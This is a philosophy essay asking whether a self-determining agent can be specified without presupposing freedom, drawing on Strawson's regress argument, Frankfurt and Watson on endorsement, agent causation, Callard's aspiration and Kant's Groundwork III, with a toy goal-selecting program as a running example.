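# Can a Rational Agent Be Specified as Self-Determining Without Presupposing Its Freedom?

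## What it means for an agent to determine itself

An agent determines itself when the agent, and not only something outside it, settles what it does or what it aims at. Immanuel Kant made this idea central to ethics in the 1780s, Johann Gottlieb Fichte built a theory of the self around it in the 1790s, and philosophers today debate it as autonomy and free will. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have tried to specify in equations or code what a self-determining agent would have to be.

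These attempts tend to run into the same problem. If an account traces an agent's choices back to their causes, it usually ends at something outside the agent, such as an upbringing, a set of genes or a programmer. If it instead describes the agent as choosing freely, it presupposes the freedom it was meant to explain. Whether there is a third option depends a good deal on what one means by an agent, by its being the source of what it does, and by circularity.

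### Agents and specifications

An agent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers disagree about what acting requires. The standard view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains action in terms of intention, so an agent is a being that can do things intentionally, typically for a reason. Other accounts require much less. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions for agency, which *Transforming Agency* (2024), a paper on large language models, presents as necessary and sufficient. The system must separate itself from its surroundings, this process must set norms that the system can meet or fail to meet, and the system must regulate its exchanges with the environment by those norms, which makes it the source of what it does. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient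 meets all three conditions without plans or intentions.

To specify an agent is to state conditions that a thing must meet, as those three do, or to write down a model or program that would be one. If we state conditions, they can form different kinds of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates stipulative definitions, which only assign a meaning, from descriptive ones, which also have to fit the way people already use the word. Philosophers who define "free" want that fit. Anyone can stipulate that "self-determining" means "able to edit its own settings". That definition can't have counterexamples, but it doesn't establish whether such a system determines itself in the sense people had been asking about. A model raises the same question after it has been written down, because its equations may be sound even if the thing they describe isn't self-determining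 in that sense.

A very small program might have three candidate goals, A, B and C. A rule R reads the program's records and returns one of the three, which the program then pursues. The program is also allowed to rewrite R. This description doesn't mention freedom. If the program rewrites R and, as a result, drops A and takes up B, has it determined itself?

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) sort agency into four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", where laws specific to the agent help determine what it does. They observe that philosophers who discuss morality and free will typically mean the fourth level. With R fixed, the little program only switches between goals listed by someone else. Letting it rewrite R would seem to move it up, but how far depends on what does the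 rewriting.

Whether an agent determines itself also depends on where one draws its boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) starts from four conditions for agency. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that checking any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not dictate. Even the seemingly clear judgments that a bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, and that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not, depend on which causal variables one puts in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as pursuing the goal of 20 degrees. In the same way, if the boundary runs around the whole program, R is part of the agent and the agent picks its own goal. If the boundary runs only around the part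 that pursues goals, R is an outside controller, even though the code is the same. The paper's argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, and it leaves open how one should choose a frame, so it does not establish that self-determination is only a matter of the observer's choice. But anyone who says that an act "starts with" an agent needs to justify where they drew the agent's boundary.

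### What self-determination is not

Self-determination is most easily confused with independence from outside control. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous when no one holds a revocable mandate over it, "even if its goals originally came from outside". His example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The definition is sensible for Ferreira's purpose, which is to work out who answers for a system's behaviour. But the program takes no one's orders and still got its aim of winning from its designers, so it is independent without being self-determining in its aims.

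Self-control also differs from self-determination. A woman might keep every resolution and resist every temptation, yet have had an education that left her unable to question her own attitudes. On one family of views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), her "programmers" govern her, and her discipline makes her serve their aims more reliably. Some philosophers also think a person can be autonomous without self-control, and count an addict as autonomous if she has no objection to her irresistible craving.

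Unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to determine itself. Nobody can forecast a double pendulum's swings for long, although its starting position and the laws of mechanics fix every movement, and no one thinks it decides how to move. An honest friend will predictably return a lost wallet, and her predictability gives no reason to deny that returning it was her own doing.

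If the little program picks its new R at random, by counting clicks from a radioactive source, no outside cause settles the outcome, but nothing about the program accounts for it either. This matters for *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), which contrasts "proxy teleology", where people supply a system's purpose from outside, with a design in which the system can revise the purpose itself. The design fixes which new purposes are admissible but not which one the system adopts. In the paper's terms, autonomy is "underdetermination, not arbitrariness". This allows for self-determination but doesn't provide it. Something must still determine which admissible purpose the system adopts, and if nothing about the system does, it is hard to see how the result differs from a random draw.

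An agent can determine itself without being free of all influence. Everything people do responds to circumstances they had no control over, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy acknowledges at the outset. Self-determination requires only that those circumstances not fully settle what the agent does.

### Being one's own ground

We can call a thing its *own ground* when something is so because of that thing itself. The phrase can mean at least three things when applied to an agent's conduct.

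In the causal sense, an agent determines itself when its acts originate in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace this idea to Aristotle, who spoke of self-movement, meaning movement whose source is in the agent. But an inner cause is not enough, as an example from Davidson shows. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His own state of mind caused the slip, but the slip was not an action.

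Theories of agency disagree about what makes a movement an action. Event-causal theories require the right mental events to cause the movement in the right way. Agent-causal theories say that the cause is the agent itself, a lasting thing rather than an event within it. Critics find this mysterious because a lasting thing doesn't explain why the act happened at one moment and not another. Volitionists trace action to uncaused acts of will. Gilbert Ryle objected that if an act of will must come before every act, another must come before that one. Volitionists can reply that acts of will are themselves actions and need no prior act of will. This stops the regress, but it treats as basic what most people wanted explained.

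In the normative sense, which is Kant's, principles bind the agent because it gives them to itself. *Autonomy, ethical*, Andrews Reath's 1998 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Kant held rational agents to be bound only by principles that originate in their own reason. Desire, convention and the will of God provide reasons for action only if the agent takes them to. A soldier who obeys without ever asking whether he should is the source of his marching as much as anyone is of theirs, but the principle he acts on comes from outside his own reason.

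In the constitutive sense, the agent makes itself the agent it is. For example, a bacterium's metabolism maintains the cell that carries it out. *Transforming Agency* describes a human being as a mesh of habits who asserts an identity through the actions that come out of them.

The three conditions for minimal agency link these senses. Under them, a system sets its norms by producing itself, and those norms make it the source of its acts. But a bacterium has norms only in the sense that some things sustain it and others destroy it. It cannot consider staying alive and decide against it, whereas Kant's agent can critically assess any proposed reason. So proving that a system produces and maintains itself would leave open whether it gives itself principles.

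### Four kinds of circle

A circle is vicious when we define, explain or justify a thing by something that already requires it. Self-reference without this defect is benign. What counts as the defect depends on whether we are defining, explaining or justifying.

ICAR's *Vicious Circle*, an entry on argumentation from a French research laboratory, says that circularity is welcome in definitions but unwelcome in proofs and explanations. This is roughly right for some definitions but too generous for others. Mathematicians define powers with two clauses: *m*⁰ = 1, and *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ · *m*. The second clause looks circular because it uses powers to define powers, but each use refers to a smaller exponent, and the process stops at zero.

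The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions gives an example of a circular definition, in which something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is G. If we assume that Plato is G, the definition confirms it, and if we assume that he isn't, it confirms that too. If Aristotle is G, it follows that he is not, and if he is not, it follows that he is. So one circular definition can settle a case, leave another open and contradict itself on a third. Bertrand Russell wanted to ban a broad class of circular definitions, on the principle that whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection. The more recent revision theory allows them and treats the definition as a rule for improving a first guess. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a stable answer for Socrates but never for Aristotle.

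Suppose we define a self-determining agent as one that makes self-determined choices, and a self-determined choice as one made by a self-determining agent. This definition is consistent but useless, because any agent that makes choices can be assumed either to be self-determining or not to be, without contradicting the definition.

On ICAR's account, an explanation is circular when the thing that explains is at least as obscure as the thing it explains. For example, citing a person's free will to explain why she chose freely is circular. The explanation may contain nothing false, but it doesn't help anyone understand the choice better.

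In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus describes circular justification, in which a proof depends on what it is meant to establish. For example, someone might trust the senses because reason supports them, and trust reason because the senses support it. Sextus concludes that neither can be established first, so one should suspend judgment about both.

To form an intention, an agent has to treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should take someone else's advice. If she tries to decide whether she has any authority over her actions, she is already using that authority. Kant similarly held that a rational being must presuppose its freedom in order to act. This presupposition is harmless unless someone treats the fact that she cannot avoid the belief as proof that it is true. A swimmer far from shore may have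 to believe that she can make it in order to keep swimming, but believing it does not make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy makes the related point that a person can have authority over her motives without real power over them, just as a head of state can hold office while others make the decisions.

### Who chose R?

Sextus used the circle alongside two other modes of argument. If someone asks for the proof of a claim, and then for the proof of that proof, the answers can go on forever, return to something already in dispute, or stop at an assumption that has no proof. Philosophers now call this Agrippa's trilemma. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that the three modes are weak separately but strong together, because escaping one leads into another.

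The same three-way choice arises when we ask what chose something instead of what proves it. In the little program, R chose the goal, but we can then ask who or what chose R. Galen Strawson's argument that no one can be ultimately responsible for what they do depends on the regress.

Perhaps the programmer wrote R. Then the program has a starting point that it did not choose. The programmer may have had excellent reasons for writing R, but they were her reasons and not the program's. Sextus had a different defect in mind. He complained that an unproved assumption is arbitrary, deserving no more credence than its opposite, and R need not be arbitrary in this way if the programmer had good reasons for it.

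Perhaps the program chose its rule using an earlier rule, and chose that one using a rule earlier still. In any real machine this regress of grounds is short, because it ends at the version in place on the first day, which the programmer chose.

R may also have been selected by R itself. Suppose the program uses its current rule to select which rule to have, and write F(R) for the rule that R would install. If F(R) = R, then R is a *fixed point* of F, an input that the function returns unchanged, and the program keeps R. This circle is easy to build, but more than one rule can select itself, including rules that return different goals, A and B. Whichever rule is in place stays in place, and the fact that it selects itself gives no reason why the program should have that rule rather than the other. This was Plato's predicament. Aristotle's arises if one rule always installs a second and the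 second always reinstalls the first, because the program then never settles.

Ohmura and colleagues face the same choice on a larger scale. They hold that any account of how an act begins that stays on a single causal level ends in circular causation or an infinite regress, so they use two levels. On the lower one, a law *p* moves the physical states of body and brain so as to shrink an error, the gap between the two sides of an equation. On the upper one, a law *P* changes which equation the lower level has to satisfy:

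*c*(T+1), *w*(T+1) = *P*(*c*(T), *w*(T))

Here *c* is the sequence of symbols that spells out the equation, and *w* stands for other variables outside the lower-level states that *P* is supposed to govern. *P* serves as the "I". Because *P* is inside the system, an act can begin there without being triggered from outside.

This answers the question of where an act starts. It does not answer the question about R, because nothing in the model chooses the law *P*. Ohmura and colleagues grant that it is not yet fully clear how "meaningful" goals are set from within. Alfred Mele raised another objection against David Velleman, who had argued that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent. Mele replied that desires do not deliberate or decide, as agents do. A law that updates a sequence of symbols does not seem to do so either.

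Philosophers disagree about how much an unchosen start matters. Coherentists about autonomy think that an agent governs itself when its motives fit its own point of view, however it acquired that point of view. They could accept that a program governs itself by a rule from the programmer, provided the program has a point of view at all. Others require that the agent be able to evaluate its motives by its own reasoning, and some of them also require that it be able to change its mind when it finds good reason to. For them, the permission to rewrite R matters somewhat, although having the power to rewrite it is different from exercising that power. Incompatibilists think that an agent does not govern itself if causes independent of it fully explain what it does. No number of rewritings would satisfy them if each one follows from the previous R and the first R came from the programmer.

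## The regress argument: whether anything can be its own ground

The question of who chose R applies to people too, because they also choose by principles that came from somewhere. Again, the answers can continue forever, form a circle or stop at something unchosen. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson concludes from this that no one is ultimately responsible for anything. He calls his reasoning the Basic Argument. The premises of its shortest version are that nothing can cause itself and that a truly responsible agent would have to have caused itself, at least in some mental respects. Strawson thinks the argument holds whether or not determinism is true, that is, whether or not earlier events necessitate everything that happens.

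### The Basic Argument step by step

In one of Strawson's examples, you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake when someone on the shop steps shakes a collecting tin for the charity Oxfam. Suppose a woman in this position donates the note. The longer version of the argument then runs as follows.

1. She gave the money for a reason, and what people do for reasons depends on how they are mentally, including their values and preferences.
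2. So to be ultimately responsible for giving it, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is mentally, at least in the respects that led her to give.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and the choice must have worked.
4. She could make a reasoned choice about how to be only if she already had some principles to choose by. Call them P1.
5. To be responsible for what she chose using P1, she must be responsible for having P1. So she must have chosen P1 as well, using some earlier principles P2, and so on.

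She would have to complete an infinite series of choices before she could be responsible for one donation. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, a critique of the argument, points out that even a being with an infinite past would be no better off, because each of its choices would need to get its responsibility from an earlier one, and no choice would have any to begin with. An act that started the series would have to make the being responsible for how it is, but the being could perform that act responsibly only if it were already responsible for how it is. On Strawson's terms, then, ultimate responsibility is logically impossible.

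Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. The woman may once have been stingy and worked hard at becoming generous. But why she wanted to change, and how far she succeeded, depended on how she already was. If we trace her efforts at self-improvement back far enough, we reach the first one, which she made because of her genes and early experience. Chance may also have played a part, but she isn't responsible for chance.

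Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that some people justly go to hell and others to heaven, which one can understand without believing in either place. *The Bounds of Freedom*, his later handbook chapter on the same argument, defines it more plainly: a person is ultimately responsible only if punishing or rewarding her could be fair even when it served no practical purpose. He thinks that no one meets this standard, and that punishing people for what they do is ultimately no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour.

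### Whether responsibility has to be inherited

Few critics dispute that people act as they do because of how they are. Most people never choose their traits, so one might object to the requirement that the woman *chose* to be generous, but something like it seems necessary if she has to be responsible for the trait. If she became generous after hitting her head in a fall she caused, she caused the change but still deserves no credit for it. *The Bounds of Freedom* allows for a weaker kind of choice, in which a person examines her existing character and endorses it while able to change it. This doesn't stop the regress either, because she would endorse it on the basis of her existing values.

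Most critics therefore reject the claim that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the traits behind it. Some reverse the argument, saying they are more confident that people can be responsible than that this claim is true. Hartman tries to go further by describing how responsibility could arise without any prior responsibility. When a child first acquires the relevant capacities, such as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, she becomes slightly responsible for what she does. Her actions then shape her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too. This makes her more responsible for her later actions, until eventually she is fully responsible.

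Treating responsibility as a matter of degree doesn't stop the regress by itself. Suppose we score responsibility from zero upwards. On Strawson's view, an act can score above zero only if some trait that explains it does, and a trait can score above zero only if an earlier act that produced it does. A newborn's traits all score zero, so every later act and trait also scores zero, no matter how gradually she grows up. Hartman's account avoids this only because it drops the first condition, so that the child's early acts can score above zero because of capacities she isn't responsible for at all. If this is legitimate, it would have stopped the regress even if responsibility were all or nothing.

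Strawson had already considered a similar idea. He agrees that people feel responsible simply because they are fully aware of their options and can deliberate about them. On the steps of the shop, it seems obvious to the woman that what she does next is up to her. But some reasons weigh more with her than others, and Strawson thinks her mental nature explains why. Her capacity to consider the reasons doesn't explain why she gives to the collecting tin instead of buying the cake. Hartman could accept all of this and still deny that the woman needs to be responsible for her nature.

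So it matters a lot what supports the claim that she does. Strawson appeals to ordinary thought. He points out that people tend to identify with their characters and feel answerable for them, and he quotes Kant, Jean-Paul Sartre, a historian and a British education minister as saying that people make or choose what they are. These quotations show that some people have held the view, but they're weak evidence that it is part of common sense. Hartman thinks common sense supports both sides. In his example, two citizens would both help a beggar if they'd had a good upbringing, but only one had it. She helps and the other walks past. Most people would praise her more, even though luck explains the difference. They would also accept that nobody deserves praise for what is outside their control. Since these two intuitions conflict, Strawson can't settle the matter by appealing to one of them.

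Hartman also offers an explanation of why Strawson's claim seems so plausible. In an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, a dictator raises his son JoJo to admire him, and JoJo grows up to torture people on a whim. Many people hesitate to blame JoJo fully because he didn't choose his upbringing. Hartman thinks they overgeneralise if they conclude that every unchosen trait reduces responsibility, because it also matters what the luck did to the person. JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to see moral reasons, whereas a normal upbringing creates that ability, and an unchosen taste for green curry has no effect on it. Hartman admits that this explains why someone might mistakenly believe Strawson's claim but doesn't prove the claim false. Unchosen capacities could be necessary for responsibility in one way and still rule it out in another.

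### Whether anyone needs the "ultimate" kind

Another response accepts the argument but denies that it matters. Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, often say that a responsible person is just a normal adult acting without compulsion. Many people fit that description, regardless of what made them the way they are.

Strawson agrees that people are responsible in this sense. But he replies that most people care about a different sense, because this one can't make punishment fair when punishment serves no purpose. A compatibilist can answer that punishing a normal adult who knew what he was doing is fair even if it serves no purpose. *The Bounds of Freedom* then says "We may have reached the end of argument" and more or less gives up on persuading the other side.

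Hartman argues this point with a dilemma. If Strawson's standard is a condition on the responsibility that people ordinarily take themselves to have, it is much too demanding. If it is a condition on some other kind, nobody ever thought they had that kind, and they lose nothing by finding out that they don't. Strawson's standard does at least require control over only the mental features that explain an act, rather than over everything the act depends on, which would include the sun's not going out.

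The dilemma assumes that people wouldn't want something incoherent, but Mickelson (2019), in *Free Will, Self-Creation, and the Paradox of Moral Luck*, gives a reason to doubt this. Ordinary judgments about luck and blame contradict each other, so we should expect to find something incoherent in the idea behind them. Mickelson thinks it is the idea of being the true source of one's actions. Strawson similarly points out that we can tell there are no round squares because we know what one would have to be.

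The Basic Argument doesn't rule out every kind of ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* notes that sceptics who deny that anyone deserves blame in this basic sense can still hold that some actions reflect an agent's identity, and so belong to the agent in a way that others don't. If we assume that whatever came from genes, upbringing and chance can't also belong to the agent, the argument threatens even self-determination, which requires less than ultimate responsibility. If we reject that assumption, we still have to say which of an agent's unchosen motives are its own.

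### Frankfurt, Watson and the regress of endorsement

Philosophers who study autonomy have tried to answer this without any interest in heaven or hell. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 proposal starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who craves a drug may also want the craving not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, a force that isn't his own has moved him. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to act on it, so he has made it his own. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it a "wanton".

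Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to act on that want. Frankfurt sides with the higher-order desire, but the fact that it is about another desire doesn't explain why it has more authority to represent the addict. Frankfurt's theory allows that the addict could be a wanton about his higher-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If we say a third-order desire supports the second-order one, we can ask the same question about the third.

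Watson himself proposed that an agent's point of view consists of her judgments about what is worth doing. This explains more than a ranking of desires does, because judging something worthwhile already involves taking a stand on it. But people can feel estranged from their value judgments too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet can't recognise herself in doing it. If she keeps the child, it's far from obvious that she has failed to govern herself.

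Frankfurt tried to block the regress by saying that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, after which no question about higher levels remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why this is the right place to stop. In later essays Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has checked his arithmetic and is confident that checking again would give the same answer has a good reason to stop, even though he could keep checking forever. Similarly, a person is *wholehearted* about a desire when she has no reservations about it and no inclination to change her state of mind. Wholeheartedness isn't another attitude, so no higher attitude has to endorse it.

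This stops the regress, but it makes autonomy fairly easy to fake. Brainwashing could leave a person with no reservations about a motive that someone else planted. Frankfurt could accept that she is still autonomous, because on his view it doesn't matter where her attitudes came from. Those who find this hard to believe usually add a condition on how she acquired them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is very hard to say which ways of acquiring attitudes undermine autonomy without relying on the notion of autonomy. If the acceptable histories are just the ones in which the person governed herself, the definition is circular.

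One could also look for an attitude that no agent can disown. The best candidate is the desire to govern oneself, since trying to reject it would itself be an attempt to govern oneself. But if this desire motivates everything an agent does, it is also present when a craving overpowers her. So it can't distinguish the cases in which she governs herself from those in which she doesn't.

### The first autonomous act

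Every autonomous adult was once an infant without autonomy. Suppose an attitude can make an act autonomous only if the agent already holds that attitude autonomously, and she can come to hold it autonomously only through an earlier autonomous act. Then there can be no first autonomous act, and no one is ever autonomous. This is the Basic Argument with autonomy in place of responsibility, and the same problem arises for designed agents, which get their first attitudes from a designer.

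If autonomy can come only from autonomy, a child who starts with none will never have any. Saying that children become autonomous gradually, with no exact moment when it happens, doesn't solve this problem. An account of the first autonomous act has to allow attitudes that the agent *doesn't* hold autonomously to make an act autonomous.

We might decide whether an act is an agent's own by looking at what her attitudes allow her to do. A four-year-old shares her toys because her parents told her to. At nine she shares with an unpopular classmate although her friends object, and she can explain why. She still got the value of sharing from her parents, and the ability to think about it from them or from her genes. But she can now apply the value to cases they never mentioned, and use it to criticise them when they're selfish. It seems reasonable to call the act hers. This changes nothing for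 someone who holds Strawson's standard, since the child had no say in acquiring either the value or the ability. For anyone else, her unchosen start is less of a problem than it looked, as long as it included an ability to revise what came with it.

### Agent causation

In a 1964 lecture, Roderick Chisholm argued that a person isn't responsible for an act if earlier events caused it or if nothing caused it. She can be responsible only if she herself, rather than some event in her, caused it. Chisholm borrowed an illustration from Aristotle in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Events in the man's brain and muscles come before his hand moves, but Chisholm held that the man himself causes the first of these events and that nothing causes him to do so.

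Chisholm's view has an advantage over theories that put the starting point in an undetermined event. Robert Kane, for example, thinks people form themselves through efforts of will in hard choices, typically between duty and desire, where it is undetermined which side will win. Strawson asks why a person whose effort happens to turn out well isn't merely lucky. Chisholm can answer that the outcome doesn't just happen, because the agent settles it.

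The usual complaint is that this names the starting point without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy presents a dilemma. If the agent does something in order to cause her act, she has undergone a change, and that change is an event that itself needs a cause. If she doesn't, it is unclear how she exerts her power at all. Chisholm replied that causation between events is no clearer. Nobody can say very well what it adds to one event's following another, yet we don't conclude that events never cause anything.

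That's a fair reply to the charge that agent causation is mysterious, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose as she did. Strawson raises this question about a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides between duty and desire. He argues that this self must also have some nature and will decide as it does because of that nature, so we can ask whether it is responsible for having it. Defenders of agent causation can say that the agent saw reasons for both options, picked one, and acted for the reasons that favoured it. They think she needs control over the act but needn't have made the nature she acts from.

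If they are right, agent causation breaks the regress. But the power they attribute to the agent is a power to settle what she does without anything else settling it, which is very close to what we meant by self-determination. Someone who already believes that people have this power will find the theory a good description of it, but the theory gives much less help in explaining how anything could have such a power, or how to build an agent that has it.

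### Aspiration

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for a single act in which a person creates herself. She studies how people slowly come to care about something. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something in it that she can't hear yet. She finds the symphonies dull, and to sit through them she has to bribe herself or rely on the prospect of a good grade. After some years she loves the music for its own sake.

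Self-creation of this sort faces a dilemma much like Strawson's. If the student's old values already supported loving music, she has only worked out what she was committed to and hasn't acquired a new value. If they didn't, it seems she had no reason of her own to acquire one. Callard answers that aspirants act on what she calls "proleptic" reasons. The student has some grasp of the value of music, knows that her grasp is poor, and treats the class as a way to improve it. Only her later self will understand the full reason for what she is doing. Her earlier self causes the later one, but she doesn't design it from values she already has, and instead looks up to it as a standard she is trying to meet.

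I think this describes how people change better than the Basic Argument, which requires every change to start from a finished set of principles. It shows how someone can play a real part in forming her own values without having chosen them in advance, but it doesn't show that she is ultimately responsible for them. Something, perhaps a teacher's encouragement, still explains why she signed up for the class when her brother didn't.

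It's also hard to say whether the value is hers when she starts. She doesn't love the music yet, so it isn't hers in the way it will be later. Her later love can't by itself make it hers retroactively, because a recruit to a cult may also sense that she is missing something, work for years to see it, and end up grateful that she did. The music student seems to differ from the recruit because she can find out that she was wrong. She can listen carefully, decide that the symphonies really are dull, and quit, while the cult tries hard to keep the recruit from reaching a similar conclusion. If so, the value is partly the student's own from the first lesson, because she is already judging it for herself, using an ability she did nothing to acquire.

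## Kant's circle: having to presuppose freedom in order to act

While the music student decides whether the symphonies are dull, she has to treat the verdict as her own judgment. If she came to think it came from tiredness, she would stop trusting it and listen again another day. Kant thought rational beings are in this position whenever they judge or act. In the last part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tried to use this idea to show that morality binds them. Partway through, he admitted that his argument seemed circular.

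### From a free will to the Moral Law

Earlier in the book Kant argues that morality, if it is real, comes down to one principle, the Moral Law. It requires people to act only on maxims, or personal principles, that could serve as laws for everyone. Human beings don't always comply, so they experience it as a command, which Kant calls the categorical imperative. "Don't lie if you want to keep your reputation" doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care about her reputation, but the categorical imperative forbids lying regardless of what she wants.

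This doesn't show that anyone is subject to the Moral Law, because morality might be an illusion. Kant next works out what a free will would have to be.

1. A will is a kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational.
2. A will is free if it can work without "alien causes" determining it. For Kant these include the person's own desires.
3. Causality involves law. If one thing causes another, then given the first, the second must follow.
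4. So a free will can't be lawless. It must work according to some law.
5. That law can't come from anything else, because then an alien cause would determine the will after all.
6. So a free will is a law to itself, which is what Kant means by autonomy.
7. A will that is a law to itself acts only on maxims that could also be universal laws, and this is what the Moral Law requires.
8. Therefore "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same".

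Scholars follow Henry Allison in calling the conclusion the Reciprocity Thesis, because it makes freedom and the Moral Law imply each other. A will "under" moral laws is subject to them but may still break them.

One might doubt that a free will needs any law, since a lecturer who bursts into song for no reason could seem freer than one who sticks to his notes. Ware, in *Kant on Freedom* (2023), defends Kant by tracing step 4 to a general principle, that nothing can be a cause unless it has a settled way of working. We couldn't have a unified experience of the world if water at sea level boiled at 72°C on some days and 97°C on others, instead of always at 100°C. A will with no settled way of working would be like the program that picks its rule by counting radioactive clicks. But Chisholm thought that an agent can cause an act without being caused to, and he needn't accept that a law governs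 how she does it. So unless Ware's principle is right, step 4 assumes that Chisholm is wrong.

Kant also moves quickly from "its own law" to "a universal law". O'Neill (1989), in *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III*, calls the reasoning sketchy and fills it in. Desires come and go because of causes that ultimately lie outside the agent, so a will independent of alien causes can't take its law from desires. Any law that remains must hold for every rational agent, whatever she wants. This raises the questions of why reason isn't alien too and how anyone can be bound by a law she gives herself. O'Neill replies that the principles of reason are just those that thinking can follow without relying on an outside authority, such as a church, a state or personal preference. On her reading, Kant starts from autonomy rather than deriving it from reason, and principles count as principles of reason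 because self-disciplined thinkers can use them. It is hard to see how this could give us all of reason, including the rules of logic, but it explains why Kant doesn't regard reason as another outside influence.

### Acting "under the idea of freedom"

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only what follows if someone is free. To fill this gap, Kant claims that any being that can act only "under the idea of freedom" is really free "in a practical respect". That is, every law that would bind a free being also binds this one, whether or not anyone can prove that it is free. He doesn't appeal to the feeling of freedom, which would at best be a fact about human beings, or try to prove freedom as a truth about the world.

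Kant thinks rational beings have to act under the idea of freedom, because reason must regard itself as the author of its principles. He means that nobody can knowingly let something other than reason direct her judgments, since she would then have to attribute them to impulse. Mieth and Rosenthal (2006), in *Freedom Must be Presupposed as a Property of the Will*, give the example of someone who judges a course of action best, then takes the judgment back by adding that he thinks so only because he skipped breakfast. You can explain someone else's judgment this way, or one you made yesterday, but not one you are making now. The point applies to beliefs as much as to decisions.

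This is a strong argument, but it isn't obvious what kind of freedom it supports. Mieth and Rosenthal distinguish five:

- thinking and acting according to the laws of reason
- not being determined by the laws of nature
- starting new causal chains
- acting on laws one has given oneself
- having alternatives that nothing settles in advance

They conclude that a reasoner only has to assume she is following the laws of reason, which they call freedom as rationality. She can assume this while believing that natural causes determine her thoughts, just as a pocket calculator follows both the laws of physics and the laws of arithmetic. Natural causes might have produced people who usually recognise a good argument.

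Kant disagreed, and in a review published two years before the *Groundwork* he accused the determinist Johann Heinrich Schulz of refuting himself, because Schulz had to assume that objective grounds determined his own judgment. Mieth and Rosenthal answer that Schulz could assume this and also hold that natural causes had made him able to grasp those grounds. Kant later compared such a mind to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. The comparison may count against such a mind's responsibility for what it does, but not against its ability to reason.

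A reasoner doesn't have to assume her decision could go either way. If she thinks that only one option is reasonable and that she will do what reason requires, she has to expect to choose it. Kant wouldn't count this as a loss of freedom. Ware describes a perfectly good will, which would never break a promise and would be no less free for that. As for giving oneself laws, a reasoner must approve of the laws of reason while she uses them, but she needn't have made them.

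Kant's derivation of the Moral Law starts from a will that alien causes don't determine. But the breakfast example shows only that a person has to regard herself as following reason, which she could do even if alien causes determined everything she did.

### The circle

Kant himself had a different worry. He says we take ourselves to be free in order to think of ourselves as being under moral laws, and then think of ourselves as being under those laws because we have taken ourselves to be free.

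Freedom and the Moral Law imply each other, which isn't a problem in itself. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, and nobody calls that a vicious circle. But suppose someone says that a triangle's sides must be equal because its angles are, and that its angles must be equal because its sides are, without having measured either. He has given us no reason to believe that the triangle is equilateral. Kant's circle is this kind of failure to justify, like the one Sextus described with reason and the senses, rather than a flaw in a definition.

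The claim that we have to judge by reason doesn't mention morality, so it's less obvious where the argument relied on the Moral Law. Tenenbaum offers an explanation in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*. A being might reason well about how to get what it wants but always take its aims from its desires. David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, thought humans are like this. Such a being could pass the breakfast test, because it too has to regard its conclusions about means as reasoned. But it wouldn't be free in Kant's sense, because reason alone could never move it to act. To know that we are not like this, we need evidence that reason can move us without desire. Tenenbaum thinks our only evidence is that we care about doing what the Moral Law requires. If so, we relied on the law when we first called ourselves free.

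### Two standpoints

Kant tries to escape the circle by asking whether we take one standpoint when we think of ourselves as free causes and another when we look at our actions as events in the world. He thinks even ordinary people understand that the senses show us things only as they affect us, not as they are in themselves. Introspection likewise shows a person her feelings and desires only as they appear to her. Seen this way, she belongs to the "world of sense" and falls under the laws of nature. But she also finds reason in herself, which forms ideas that go far beyond anything the senses could give her. Kant calls this "pure self-activity" and concludes that she must also count herself as a member of an "intelligible world", whose laws come from reason alone.

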